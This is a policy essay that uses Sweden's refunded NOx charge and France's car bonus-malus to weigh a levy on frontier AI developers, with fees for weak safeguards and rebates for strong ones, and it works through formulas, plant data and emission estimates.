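# Feebates and refunded emission charges as models for a levy on AI risk with rebates for safeguards

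## How charges that are paid back to the payers work

A feebate combines a fee on products or firms that perform worse than a set level with a rebate to those that perform better. Under a refunded emission charge, firms pay for each unit of pollution, and the revenue is returned to the same firms in shares based on something other than their emissions. Governments use both mainly in environmental policy. France has charged buyers of high-emission cars and paid buyers of low-emission ones since 2008. Since 1992, Sweden has run a refunded charge on large boilers' emissions of nitrogen oxides, which form when fuel burns, harm the lungs, and acidify soil and water.

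A levy of this kind might also suit the developers of the most capable AI systems, who differ in how much they do to prevent harm. It would move money from careless developers to careful ones. Judging whether this could work requires understanding the problem that existing schemes are meant to solve and how they affect the firms they cover.

### External harm and the double bill

An external harm is an uncompensated cost that falls on people who had no part in causing it. Faivre and Cen (2026) write in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that market prices do not reflect this cost, so the firm that causes it has no financial reason to cause less. The economist Arthur Pigou set out the problem in 1920, using factory smoke as an example, and proposed a tax as one remedy. A corrective, or Pigouvian, tax charges the polluter for each unit of pollution at a rate equal to the damage that one more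 unit does. The polluter then removes each unit that costs less to remove than the tax on it, and pays the tax on the rest.

Firms dislike emission taxes because they pay both to cut emissions and for the emissions that remain. For example, a plant might emit 30,000 kilograms of nitrogen oxides a year and be able to remove 10,000 of them for 30 Swedish kronor (SEK) each. At a tax of 40 SEK per kilogram, the plant saves money by spending 300,000 SEK on the cleanup to avoid 400,000 SEK of tax, but it still owes 800,000 SEK on the other 20,000 kilograms. Taxing the remaining pollution makes sense for the public because that pollution still does damage, but the plant pays far more in tax than for the cleanup and gets nothing in return for the tax.

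*Output-Based Refunding of Emission Payments* (Sterner and Höglund, 2000) traces much of the resistance to environmental taxes to this double cost. The burden tends to be heaviest in the first couple of years, when firms are also paying for new equipment, and firms can threaten to move abroad or close. A government that gives way may set the rate too low to have much effect. *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2010) gives the example of France, which introduced a charge on nitrogen oxides in 1990 but kept it to about one percent of the Swedish level because of worries about competitiveness. Researchers found no measurable effect on emissions, but France also did not require continuous monitoring, so the low rate may not be the whole explanation.

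### One formula for both schemes

A refund takes away most of the second bill. Four quantities are enough to describe how:

- *x* is the firm's emission intensity, its pollution per unit of output, for example kilograms of nitrogen oxides per gigawatt-hour (GWh) of useful energy.
- *q* is the firm's output.
- *p* is the pivot point, the intensity at which a firm neither pays nor receives.
- *t* is the levy rate, the money that changes hands for each unit of distance from the pivot.

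The firm's bill is then

net payment = t × (x − p) × q

Parry (2023), an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), calculates the fee on a car as the price of carbon dioxide (CO2), times the gap between the car's emissions per kilometre and the fleet average, times the car's output, measured as the kilometres it will drive in its lifetime. A positive result is a fee and a negative one is a rebate. With invented but plausible numbers, a car that emits 20 grams per kilometre more than the average and runs for 200,000 kilometres releases four extra tonnes, so at 50 dollars a tonne its buyer pays 200 dollars. The International Transport Forum's *Feebates* also uses a linear formula for cars but reverses the sign, so a positive number is a rebate to the buyer.

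Because the fee or rebate changes in a straight line with emissions, saving a gram is worth the same for a very dirty car as for a very clean one. The International Council on Clean Transportation's *Best Practices for Feebate Program Design and Implementation* (2010) recommends payments that vary continuously in this way for maximum effect.

A scheme is revenue-neutral if it pays out as much as it collects, apart from administrative costs. If the firms' total emissions are E and their total output is Q, their net payments add up to t × (E − p × Q). This is zero exactly when the pivot p equals E/Q, the firms' average intensity weighted by output. A higher pivot leaves the fund short, and a lower one leaves a surplus.

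The refunded charge looks different on paper. Each firm first pays t for every kilogram it emits, which comes to t × x × q. The whole pot, t × E, then goes back to the firms in proportion to output, a method known as output-based refunding, and each firm gets the fraction q/Q of it. Subtract the refund from the charge and the result is t × x × q − t × E × q/Q, which rearranges to

net payment = t × (x − E/Q) × q

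This is the feebate formula with the group average in place of p, so Sweden's refunded charge is a feebate whose pivot moves with the group average. Its charges and refunds always balance, while those of a feebate with a pivot fixed in advance balance only if the forecast used to set it was right.

### Three plants

Suppose three plants each deliver 100 GWh of useful energy, with a charge of 40 SEK per kilogram, the rate at which Sweden started.

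| Plant | Intensity (kg per GWh) | Charge paid (million SEK) | Refund (million SEK) | Net result (million SEK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 200 | 0.8 | 1.2 | +0.4 |
| Middle | 300 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Dirty | 400 | 1.6 | 1.2 | −0.4 |

The three plants pay 3.6 million SEK in total. Their outputs are equal, so each gets back a third, or 1.2 million SEK. The formula gives each plant's net payment directly. For the dirty plant, it is 40 × (400 − 300) × 100 = 400,000 SEK. Coria and Mohlin (2017) describe the combination of charge and refund as a carrot and a stick, since a firm that outperforms its peers may get back more than it pays.

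If the dirty plant cuts its intensity from 400 to 300, the group average drops from 300 to about 267, and the dirty plant's net payment falls from 400,000 to about 133,000 SEK. The middle plant has changed nothing, but it now also pays about 133,000 because the average is now below its own intensity. The clean plant's net refund shrinks from 400,000 to about 267,000. What a firm owes under a refunded charge depends on other firms' emission intensities as well as its own, which is why such a scheme counts as a relative-performance levy.

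The refund also gives cleaner plants a reason to favor a higher charge. If the rate doubled to 80 SEK and nothing else changed, the clean plant in the table would receive 800,000 SEK instead of 400,000. Fredriksson and Sterner (2005), in *The political economy of refunded emissions payment*, argue that relatively clean firms may therefore lobby for a higher charge, which would split an industry that would oppose a plain tax together.

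### What the refund leaves alone and what it removes

A charge can still work when the money is paid back, because the cost of emitting one more kilogram is different from the cost of all the kilograms together.

Go back to the plant that can remove 10,000 kilograms at 30 SEK each, and put it in a scheme with many others. Its refund depends on how much energy it delivers and on how much the whole group has paid in. Its own cleaning barely touches either. Each kilogram it removes still saves it about 40 SEK, so it still buys the equipment, just as it would under a tax. Sterner and Höglund show this formally: with many small firms, each one cleans up until the next kilogram would cost about t to remove. (With only three plants the effect is weaker. The dirty plant above saved about 27 SEK per kilogram, because a third of every krona it stopped paying would have come back to it.)

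The refund can lower the plant's total bill. Under the tax, the plant spent 300,000 SEK on cleaning and 800,000 SEK on the pollution that remained. Under the refund, if the other plants end up with the same intensity, it gets the 800,000 back and bears only the cost of cleaning. The marginal incentive to cut emissions remains, but the average firm's net payment is zero. This makes the design attractive to a government that wants a high rate and expects opposition to it.

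A tax reduces pollution by leading firms to clean up and by making the product more expensive, so that people buy less of it. The refund largely cancels the second effect. For a plant at the average of 300 kilograms per GWh, a tax of 40 SEK per kilogram adds 12,000 SEK to the cost of one more GWh, but in a refunded scheme with many plants, that GWh also earns a refund of about 12,000 SEK. A plant at 200 kilograms pays 8,000 SEK and gets back about 12,000, so it has a reason to expand. IMF staff list the same limit in a presentation on feebates, which they say encourage every way of lowering emissions intensity but do not reduce demand.

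How much it matters that a refund weakens the incentive to cut output depends on how large the charge is relative to other production costs. For Swedish energy plants, Sterner and Höglund put the equivalent tax at less than a tenth of the cost of energy and estimated that it would have cut output by only two or three percent. Losing that reduction mattered little when emissions per unit could fall a great deal. They warn that the output effect may be very important for greenhouse gases. When most of the harm comes from the amount of an activity and there are few cleaner ways of doing it, a refund gives up the tax's most useful effect, which is to reduce the activity.

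The refund also favours polluters on a question of fairness, which Sterner and Höglund describe in terms of who owns the environment. A tax treats the environment as society's property, for which the polluter pays rent, whereas a refunded charge lets polluters as a group use it free, provided they pay for a reasonable level of cleaning. The refunded charge also raises no revenue for the treasury, as Heimvik (2020) notes in *Refunded emission payments scheme*. This is a drawback for AI, because Faivre and Cen count money for public oversight among the three main reasons to tax the industry, and a revenue-neutral scheme would supply none beyond its own running costs.

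### Putting AI developers into the formula

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Faivre and Cen include catastrophic risk, such as the risk that people lose control of an AI system or use one to build a biological weapon, among the external harms of this work. The developers collect the gains from more powerful models, while the risk falls on everybody, including people not yet born. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance or size of such harm. Examples include filters that refuse dangerous requests, protection of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and monitoring of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision).

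If these companies were the payers, something would have to take the place of x, q and p.

The intensity x is the hardest term to measure. An instrument in the chimney can measure a boiler's nitrogen oxides, but a developer's x would be expected harm per unit of activity. Faivre and Cen regard that as speculative for catastrophic risks, since rare events are difficult to quantify in advance. A regulator would have to use a stand-in, perhaps the share of dangerous requests that testers manage to get past a model's filters. The size of the difference between two firms' scores also has to be meaningful, because the formula subtracts p from x and multiplies the result by money. A kilogram of nitrogen oxides is the same quantity from a paper mill as from a power station, but grades of B and C show which developer did better without showing by how much.

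Choosing a measure of output, q, is harder than it looks, because the refund rewards whatever q measures. Sterner and Höglund report that industries as different as paper and power accepted useful energy as a reasonably neutral measure. For AI, the candidates include revenue, number of users, computing power and the volume of text a model produces, and each would subsidise a different kind of growth. Some of the danger may not scale with any of them. For example, the theft of a model's weights could do the same damage whether the developer had a million customers or a hundred million.

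The pivot p could be the developers' average score or a standard set from outside the group. With an average, unless all developers score the same, some receive a rebate even when all are unsafe, and some pay a fee even when all are safe. A fixed standard avoids this, but someone has to decide how safe is safe enough. Setting the rate t is similarly difficult, because it would have to put a monetary value on one point of a safety score.

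Anyone who designs such a scheme, for boilers, cars or AI, has a series of decisions to make, and the early ones limit the later ones:

1. What to charge for, and which measure of output should divide the refund.
2. How much growth in the activity itself to accept, since rebates can enlarge a market while making it cleaner.
3. Where to put the pivot, and when to move it.
4. How to keep the measured result close to performance in real use once money depends on it.
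5. Whether the measurements are precise enough, and different assessors agree closely enough, for payments to rest on them.
6. How to preserve the incentive when the group has only a handful of members.
7. Whether the state or the industry should collect and spend the money.
8. Whether firms should trade credits with one another instead of paying fees into a common pot.
9. Whether to reward firms for doing better than their rivals at all, or to limit the total harm directly.

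## Choosing what to charge for and how to divide the refund: Sweden's nitrogen-oxide charge

In 1988 Sweden began setting individual emission limits for large combustion plants, as part of a plan to cut national emissions of nitrogen oxides by 30 percent between 1980 and 1995. According to Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, it soon became clear that the limits would not achieve this. In 1990 Parliament voted to add a charge of 40 SEK per kilogram, which took effect on 1 January 1992. The limits stayed in force.

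An emission limit gives a plant's operator no reason to cut emissions below it, and can even give the operator a reason to hide progress. Regulators often base limits on the best equipment already in use, so installing something better shows them that a stricter limit is feasible. If there are few plants, their operators may all prefer to hold back. Under a charge, every kilogram removed saves money, however clean the plant already is. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner cite a 2004 study by the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency (Naturvårdsverket), which runs the scheme. It found that after the charge was introduced, most plants emitted considerably less per unit of energy than their individual limits allowed.

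### What the instruments could reach

A boiler's nitrogen oxide emissions depend on the type of fuel, the oxygen supply, the boiler's design and size, and any cleaning equipment, so the amount of fuel burned is a poor measure of them. The agency therefore wanted instruments that measure emissions continuously, and their cost determined which plants the charge could cover. Monitoring cost 140,000 to 193,000 SEK per plant per year in the 1990s, including calibration.

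Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner give the first size threshold as 50 megawatt-hours (MWh) of useful energy a year, but they must mean gigawatt-hours (GWh). A plant delivering 50 MWh at the average intensity of 1992 would have emitted about 20 kilograms a year and owed about 800 SEK, while measuring its emissions would have cost 140,000 SEK. Naturvårdsverket's *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), the agency's yearly results, puts the threshold at 50 GWh. A plant that size would have owed about 800,000 SEK.

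As monitoring became cheaper and the charge proved effective, Sweden lowered the threshold to 40 GWh in 1996 and 25 GWh in 1997. Coverage grew from about 200 plants to about 270 and then about 400. These figures seem to count production units (single boilers, gas turbines or engines) rather than whole plants, since the agency counted 415 units at 288 plants for 2024.

Sweden left out whole industries, including cement and lime, coke, mining, refineries, blast furnaces, glass and wood board, because it feared that their costs would be too high. It also exempted recovery boilers, in which pulp mills burn spent cooking liquor to get their chemicals back. According to Naturvårdsverket's *Förslag till förändrad NOx-avgift*, a proposal from about 2022 for changing the charge, recovery boilers were exempted because in 1992 few of them had continuous monitoring and nobody had settled how to calculate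 their useful energy.

About 30 exempt recovery boilers emit almost 9,000 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year, while the roughly 400 units inside the scheme emit 11,000 to 12,000. The charge covers just under 30 percent of the nitrogen oxides from Swedish industry, power and district heating.

For most risks from frontier AI, as for recovery boilers in 1992, there is no settled measure of either the harm or the output. A regulator could start by charging for the risks that testers can already score, but the risks left out might be larger, and developers would have no financial reason to work on them.

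In Sweden, nitrogen-oxide emissions from burning fuel in industry have halved since 1990, while emissions from industrial processes, which include the recovery boilers and which the charge does not cover, have fallen by about 18 percent. Naturvårdsverket attributes the gap to the missing incentive, but that is probably only part of the explanation, because cleaning technology for recovery boilers is also less established. The forest industry association Skogsindustrierna, in its reply to the agency's proposal, raises safety problems with one of the methods.

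### Making a plant pay for bad measurement

A plant may base its bill on its own measurements only if its instruments and routines meet the agency's rules. For any period when they don't, it must declare a higher, calculated figure, so it has a financial reason to keep its instruments in order.

In 2024 Naturvårdsverket found 19 plants that had missed some requirement, usually the monthly instrument check. Calculated figures accounted for only about 79 of the 11,453 tonnes declared. The unit with the highest emission intensity that year had used the standard figure for all twelve months. For 2023, the agency rejected some of the measurements from 20 plants.

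The rule can shift a lot of money between companies. In 2018 several companies' measurements failed, and the calculated figures used instead raised the whole group's intensity from 170 to 182 kilograms per GWh. The refund rose from 8.41 to 8.86 SEK per MWh, so the companies with faulty measurements were in effect paying the others.

The Swedish EPA's guidance for plant operators, *Environmental charge for emissions of nitrogen oxides*, also requires an accredited laboratory to take its own measurements at each plant at least once a year and compare them with the plant's readings. The agency organises tests of the laboratories, visits plants, and can correct a bill up to six years later.

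This part of the scheme would be easier to apply to AI than most. A regulator could give any developer that refuses access to testers a poor performer's score, so that refusing would cost money. The metric could be imperfect, as long as the default score was bad enough that developers preferred to be tested.

### Dividing the pot by useful energy

The agency's accounts for 2024 show how the refund works. It multiplied 11,453 tonnes of nitrogen oxides by the current rate of 50 SEK per kilogram, which gave 573 million SEK. It added 20 million left over from the year before, set 20 million aside for appeals and corrections, and kept 11 million for administration. It then divided the remaining 561 million by the 65,217 GWh of useful energy the plants had delivered, which gave a refund of 8.61 SEK per MWh.

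Administration therefore took about 2 percent, whereas Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner reported less than 1 percent in 2010. The deductions also lowered the break-even emission rate slightly. A refund of 8.61 SEK per MWh covered the charge on 172 grams of nitrogen oxides, so a plant broke even at 172 kilograms per GWh, compared with a group average of 176.

Useful energy is the heat and power that a plant puts to use, whatever fuel it burns. A plant that recovers heat from its flue gas gets a larger refund without burning more fuel. The measure works for both a paper mill and a power station because both produce steam, hot water or electricity, even though the mill sells paper.

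The definition of output matters a great deal for recovery boilers, because part of the energy in the spent liquor ends up as chemical energy in the chemicals that the boiler regenerates. The agency proposed to count that energy, together with the energy in the steam and any heat recovered from the flue gas, and to subtract the steam that the boiler uses to clean itself. Leaving out the chemical energy would have shrunk every pulp mill's refund. For AI developers, a comparable question is whether the work that a company's models do on its own research counts as output. A developer that uses its best models mainly to build better ones would want it to count, though many people would see that work as the least deserving of a subsidy.

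Some industries do consistently better than others out of the division. The agency's figures for 2024 are:

| Industry | Intensity (kg per GWh) | Net result (million SEK) |
|---|---|---|
| Power and heat | 153 | +34.7 |
| Waste incineration | 147 | +16.6 |
| Chemicals | 130 | +6.3 |
| Food | 219 | −1.7 |
| Metals | 264 | −1.8 |
| Wood | 321 | −22.7 |
| Pulp and paper | 265 | −42.6 |

Only 113 of the 415 units received more than they paid, because the pivot is an average weighted by energy, and large, clean power stations and waste incinerators pull it below the level of most units.

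The charge moves money mainly from the paper and wood industries to the power, heat and waste industries, and the two groups hardly compete for customers. In AI, the money would move between direct rivals. If OpenAI scored worse than Anthropic, it would be funding the company most likely to take its customers, and it would probably contest the score much harder than a sawmill contests a payment to a district-heating plant.

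### How far emissions fell

In the three years after the charge began, average emissions per unit of energy fell by 40 percent. Between 1992 and 2007 they fell from 407 to 205 kilograms per GWh. Over the same period, the covered plants increased their energy production by 77 percent, while their total emissions, according to Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, stayed at about 15,000 tonnes a year.

| Year | Units | Useful energy (GWh) | Emissions (tonnes) | Intensity (kg per GWh) |
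|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | about 200 | about 37,500 | about 15,300 | 407 |
| 2000 | 363 | 51,399 | 12,765 | 248 |
| 2007 | 415 | 66,439 | 13,590 | 205 |
| 2010 | 475 | 85,476 | 16,337 | 191 |
| 2015 | 401 | 66,562 | 11,391 | 171 |
| 2020 | 381 | 63,159 | 10,524 | 167 |
| 2024 | 415 | 65,217 | 11,453 | 176 |

The figures from 2000 on come from the agency. The 1992 energy and tonnage are calculated from the 77 percent growth and the intensity of 407.

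The widening of the scheme distorts this comparison. The plants that joined in 1996 and 1997 had been emitting all along, so counting them raised the scheme's recorded energy and tonnage without changing what was actually emitted. They also emitted more per unit of energy. In 2007, plants producing 25 to 50 GWh averaged 330 kilograms per GWh, against 194 for the larger ones.

Those two averages allow a rough correction. An overall average of 205 implies that the smaller plants produced about 8 percent of the energy. With those excluded, energy from plants above 50 GWh grew by about 63 percent between 1992 and 2007, while their emissions fell by a little over a fifth, from about 15,300 to about 11,800 tonnes. This decline doesn't show in the flat total, and it is much smaller than the halving of intensity suggests, which matters for judging total harm. The correction is approximate because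 plants also enter and leave the scheme as their yearly production crosses the threshold.

The decline cannot all be attributed to the charge. Naturvårdsverket also names the permit system, limits based on the best available technology, and the expansion of district heating. The best evidence that the charge reduced emissions is the timing of the first steep fall and how far plants went below their permit limits, which the permits alone would not explain.

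Intensity has since stopped falling. It was 175 in 2014 and 176 in 2024, and the agency describes the scheme as stagnating. One likely reason is inflation. The charge stayed at 40 SEK for sixteen years and had lost 28 percent of its real value by 2007, which Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner thought might have contributed to a slowdown that was already visible. The increase to 50 SEK restored most of the loss. The final version of their paper dates the increase to 2006, but the agency gives 2008, and its yearly figures confirm this, as the refund jumped from 8.02 to 9.96 SEK per MWh between 2007 and 2008.

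The increase had no obvious effect on the trend. Intensity fell by 17 percent between 2000 and 2007 and by another 17 percent between 2007 and 2015. The second fall might have been smaller without the increase.

The Swedish figures show that the pressure from a relative scheme fades. The average moves each time a plant improves, but it stops moving once most plants have removed every kilogram that costs less to remove than the charge. An AI levy with a rate fixed in nominal money would weaken in the same way, probably faster if the companies' revenues were growing quickly.

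### What the reductions cost

Lena Höglund, later Höglund-Isaksson, surveyed 114 of the plants for the years 1992 to 1996. She estimated the scheme's total cost at 25 to 40 SEK per kilogram of nitrogen oxides avoided. Cleaning made up about half of this and monitoring about a fifth. Paperwork accounted for about 2 percent inside the plants and 1 percent at the agency, and the refund's subsidy to output for about 3 percent.

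The remaining 23 percent is the price Höglund put on increases in other pollutants, such as carbon monoxide, nitrous oxide and ammonia, which often result from measures that reduce nitrogen oxides. Developers under a levy could also reduce one harm while increasing another. A model that refuses more requests gets a better score on misuse tests, but it also refuses more legitimate questions from nurses and chemists, and a levy that charges only for misuse would not charge for those refusals.

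Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner conclude that the scheme's benefits at least equalled its costs, assuming that a kilogram of nitrogen oxides does at least 40 SEK of harm. The charge is also 40 SEK per kilogram, so their conclusion relies on Parliament having set it no higher than the damage.

About a third of the reductions cost nothing or almost nothing. Plants achieved them by trimming, which means adjusting the combustion process they were already running. Operators tune their boilers constantly, and the new instruments gave them one more reading to tune for. Much of the early fall may therefore have come from measuring at all, with the charge supplying the reason to look at the reading. (Such tricks are hard to patent, and the refund gives a plant a reason to keep them to itself.)

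The survey data also allow a test of whether plants minimised their costs, as the theory predicts. Höglund-Isaksson used the plants' cleaning costs to calculate the emission intensity at which each industry would have done so in 1996. The 55 energy plants were at 289 kilograms per GWh, against a predicted 300. The 28 pulp and paper plants were at 336, against a predicted 250. The 24 chemical and food plants were furthest from the prediction, at 235 against 100.

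Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner suggest that energy plants did better than predicted because public bodies owned many of them and wanted to meet environmental goals. Energy was also the product these plants sold. In a paper mill or a food factory the boiler is secondary, and managers there had more pressing concerns and missed chances to save money. Similarly, a levy on AI risk would work best on developers whose managers already track the score, and a company occupied with its next release might simply pay the levy.

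### The French comparison and the case for refunds

France's charge, which had no measurable effect, was part of a package that also covered sulphur dioxide and volatile organic compounds. Like Sweden, France returned the revenue to industry, in its case as subsidies for cleaning equipment and research. The two charges differed in their rates, the basis of the refund and the monitoring.

The French rate was about 0.4 SEK per kilogram, 1 percent of the Swedish rate. In Höglund's survey the average cleaning cost was 12 to 25 SEK per kilogram, so at the French rate almost no emission cuts would have been worth making except the free ones from trimming. Without continuous monitoring, French operators also lacked the readings they needed to find those free cuts.

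The concern about competitiveness that kept the French rate low was stronger in Sweden, because the charge would cover large plants but not their smaller competitors. The refund addressed this concern by limiting net payments. In 2024 the gross charge was 573 million SEK, but the industries that paid more than they got back together lost only 69 million SEK.

A comparison of two countries is weak evidence, and the two differed in more than the refund. The later history of the Swedish charge is another kind of test, because the agency has since tried to reduce the refund.

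### The attempt to return less

Sweden has promised to cut its nitrogen-oxide emissions by 66 percent between 2005 and 2030, but the agency forecast a cut of 57 percent. It therefore proposed extending the charge to recovery boilers, which would have their own refund group for the first five years, and refunding 60 percent of the revenue to plants instead of all of it. The agency estimated that the two changes would avoid 2,200 to 4,400 tonnes of emissions a year and cost the companies about 389 million SEK a year.

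Naturvårdsverket argued that the full refund weakens the incentive to reduce emissions and subsidises energy from combustion. The refund clearly does subsidise combustion, but its effect on the incentive is less clear, since companies would still pay 50 SEK per kilogram if the refund were smaller. The agency itself separates the effect of the charge on cleaning from the effect of the refund on a company's overall costs, and it expected the largest gain to come from extending the charge to more sources.

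The agency decided against raising the rate instead because a higher charge with a full refund would have widened the gap between net winners and net losers, which it thought would make it harder to bring in new sources. This complicates the political case for refunds, since they do little to soften opposition from firms that expect to do worse than average, whose net payments rise with the rate. The agency also thought companies would not readily accept moving directly to a plain tax on all stationary sources.

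Skogsindustrierna, the forest industry association, whose members are the largest net payers, opposed the smaller refund and called the refund a fundamental part of the charge. It also wanted a separate refund group for each industry, and asked whether even the recovery boilers were similar enough to compare. AI developers could also ask for separate groups. A company that publishes its models' weights might well argue that it belongs in a different group from one that sells access to them, and with so few companies, each group would soon have a single member.

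Aktuell Hållbarhet's *Breddad NOx-avgift får ris och ros* (2023), a trade-press report on the consultation, found that respondents supported or opposed the proposal according to whether they stood to gain or lose from it. In a joint letter in September 2023, *Låt kväveoxidavgiften vara oförändrad*, the forest and energy associations Skogsindustrierna and Energiföretagen Sverige asked the environment minister to leave the charge unchanged. They objected that the agency wanted to turn it into a fiscal tax that no longer rewarded energy efficiency, at considerable cost and with no noticeable environmental benefit.

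The energy companies are the main net recipients and the paper mills the main net payers, yet both preferred the existing charge to one that returned less. This supports the claim that refunds make a high charge acceptable, since even the net payers defended it after thirty years. But once firms have a refund they will fight to keep it, so a government that hopes to start with a refunded levy and later turn it into a tax should expect opposition. An earlier government inquiry had drafted two versions of a nitrogen-oxide tax without recommending that a tax replace the charge. Erik Thornström of the energy association, who sat on the inquiry as an expert, filed a dissent, arguing that it had not shown a tax to be more effective or more efficient.

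The government announced in its autumn 2024 budget bill that it would extend the charge to recovery boilers. The accounts for that year show that all the revenue was still refunded, except for administrative costs and the reserve.

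## Forecasting the total effect: France's bonus-malus for cars

Sweden's refund subsidises energy from large boilers, but too little to be a concern when designing a similar scheme. France's feebate for new cars, the bonus-malus, also made some products cheaper. People switched to cleaner cars, but they also bought more cars, and economists who estimated the total effect concluded that the scheme had raised CO2 emissions.

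### The 2008 schedule

The French government presented the scheme on 25 October 2007, after a national round table on the environment. Rebates applied to cars ordered from 5 December and fees to cars first registered from 1 January 2008. The scheme covered every new car, whether a household or a company bought it. The buyer paid the fee or received the rebate once, at the time of sale. The amount depended on the car's rated CO2 emissions, which come from a laboratory test and tend to be lower than its emissions on the road.

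D’Haultfœuille, Givord and Boutin (2013), in *The Environmental Effect of Green Taxation*, give the schedule and the state of the market just before it:

| Rated CO2 (g/km) | Payment in 2008 | Share of new cars in 2007 | Average price in 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 60 | rebate of €5,000 | none | – |
| 61–100 | rebate of €1,000 | under 0.1% | €12,500 |
| 101–120 | rebate of €700 | 18.4% | €15,500 |
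| 121–130 | rebate of €200 | 10.2% | €19,000 |
| 131–160 | none | 45.4% | €19,000 to €23,000 |
| 161–165 | fee of €200 | 3.2% | €23,500 |
| 166–200 | fee of €750 | 15.9% | €29,000 |
| 201–250 | fee of €1,600 | 5.0% | €40,000 |
| over 250 | fee of €2,600 | 1.9% | €60,500 |

The €5,000 rebate was for electric cars, which hardly anyone bought at the time, so in practice payments ranged from a €1,000 rebate to a €2,600 fee. They changed in steps, with a neutral band in the middle instead of the single pivot point in the feebate formula.

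The scheme also measured output in cars, whereas the IMF's formula uses kilometres driven. A French buyer who drove 5,000 kilometres a year got the same rebate as one who drove 40,000 in the same car. The payments did not depend on the CO2 that factories emit in making a car either.

### What buyers did

The rebate for cars rated at 101 to 120 grams was only about 4.7 percent of the list price, and the fee for those at 166 to 200 grams was only about 2.6 percent. Buyers still responded strongly. Between the end of 2007 and the start of 2009, the 101–120 class rose from about 20 percent of sales to nearly 50 percent, and the 166–200 class fell from nearly 15 percent to 5 percent.

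Average emissions changed much less. Between March 2008 and January 2009, the average rated emissions of new cars were only about 5 percent below the earlier trend. Many buyers had made only a tiny change, such as choosing a car rated at 120 grams of CO2 per kilometer instead of 121 or 122, which was enough to earn the larger rebate.

Total sales also rose. They were 13.4 percent higher in March to May 2008 than in September to November 2007, far more than the usual seasonal change, even though the economy was slowing and fuel prices were rising. The government had expected the scheme to pay for itself, but it cost €285 million in 2008.

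### Adding up the emissions

To find the effect on total emissions, D’Haultfœuille and colleagues compared what each potential buyer emitted with and without the scheme. Over a given period,

- a household that buys a new car emits M + A × N
- a household that keeps its old car emits A₀ × N₀

where M is the CO2 from making the new car, A is its emissions per kilometre and N is the number of kilometres driven. A₀ and N₀ are the same quantities for the old car. Households without a car count as zero. The scheme's effect is the sum over all potential buyers with the feebate, minus the sum without it.

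The sales figures came from the French carmakers' association, which records every new registration. D'Haultfœuille and colleagues sorted the cars into about 950 products by brand, model, fuel, body type, number of doors and emission class, and the buyers into 20 groups by income, employment and whether they lived in a town. The figures for kilometres driven came from a national travel survey. For M they used the French environment agency's figure of 5.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of car. By that figure, making a 1.3-tonne car emits about 7 tonnes of CO2, roughly as much as the car will emit in its first three and a half years on the road.

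The harder part was estimating what people would have bought without the scheme. D'Haultfœuille and colleagues used a nested logit, a standard demand model in which people first decide whether to buy a new car and then choose one. They compared sales in September to November 2007 with sales in March to May 2008, leaving out the months between because buyers had rushed to register high-emission cars before the fees began. They could not rely on list prices, because French dealers haggle and carmakers change their lists about once a year. Instead, they estimated directly how much each rebate or fee had shifted a car model's market share, then subtracted those shifts.

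Other things being equal, a rebate of €700 roughly doubled a car model's market share, while one of €200 had no measurable effect. With the shifts removed, the statistical model implied that the scheme had raised total sales by 13.2 percent.

They estimated that people drive about 0.5% more for each 1% fall in the cost per kilometre. A car that burns less fuel is cheaper to drive, so its owner drives it more, which is known as the rebound effect.

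The results, in thousands of tonnes of CO2 per quarter, were:

| Channel | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner mix of cars sold | −80.5 | −911.0 |
| More driving per car (rebound) | +6.1 | +499.4 |
| More cars on the road | +10.9 | +1,734.0 |
| Making the extra cars | +232.0 | +232.0 |
| Change in how long people keep cars | not counted | −506.0 |
| Total | +168.8 | +1,048.5 |
| Change in all car emissions | +1.2% | +9.2% |

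In the short run, meaning the spring of 2008, the extra cars added little to emissions from driving because most of them replaced older, dirtier cars. Without the emissions from manufacturing, the scheme would have saved about 63,000 tonnes a quarter.

The long-run estimate is a forecast for when the whole fleet has been replaced, which takes about 20 years, assuming sales stay at their spring 2008 level. The benefit from the cleaner mix then grows more than tenfold, but the rebound cancels over half of it. The extra cars no longer replace older ones but add to the fleet, which ends up 8.9 percent larger. It would have grown by 14 percent if people had kept their cars as long as before. In the model, owners scrap a car once its value falls below its scrap price, which happens sooner for a car that was cheap to buy. Cars in the 101–120 gram class therefore last 14 percent less time, and cars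 above 250 grams last 24 percent longer.

### How much rests on the extra sales

The conclusion depends mostly on the 13 percent rise in sales. In the short-run figures, each 1 percent rise in sales adds about 18,000 tonnes of emissions a quarter, while the cleaner mix cuts emissions by about 74,000 tonnes after accounting for the rebound. By this rough estimate, emissions would have fallen if sales had risen by less than about 4 percent.

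D'Haultfœuille and colleagues also repeated the analysis as if the scheme had started a year earlier and found no significant effect, so seasonal patterns do not explain the result. The long-run rise was still about 734,000 tonnes a quarter when they removed the rebound entirely, and about 768,000 when they assumed that carmakers responded by cutting the emissions of every model by 5 percent. The last test addresses one of the study's main gaps, since its data end too soon to show how carmakers redesigned their cars.

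These tests do not show whether the sales rise was permanent or whether the feebate caused all of it. A test on 2006 and 2007 cannot rule out another cause specific to the spring of 2008. Some buyers may also have replaced their cars a year or two early to get the rebate, in which case sales would have dropped later. D'Haultfœuille and colleagues argue that most of this effect had passed by March. They note that the number of cars in France rose by 225,000 between 2007 and 2008, and that the share of households with a car rose from 82.4 to 82.7 percent. These figures are weak evidence for a 20-year forecast.

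In a later study, *Winners and Losers*, Durrmeyer (2021) estimated a much smaller rise. She modelled carmakers' pricing as well as buyers' choices and simulated the 2008 market without the feebate. She counted only the effect of the money, not any change in attitudes the scheme may have caused. In an earlier draft, Durrmeyer (2019) put the extra sales at 2 percent, or about 24,000 cars. The average new car emitted 1.6 percent less CO2, but total yearly emissions from new cars still rose slightly. She notes that if the extra cars replaced old ones, the small environmental loss could become a gain.

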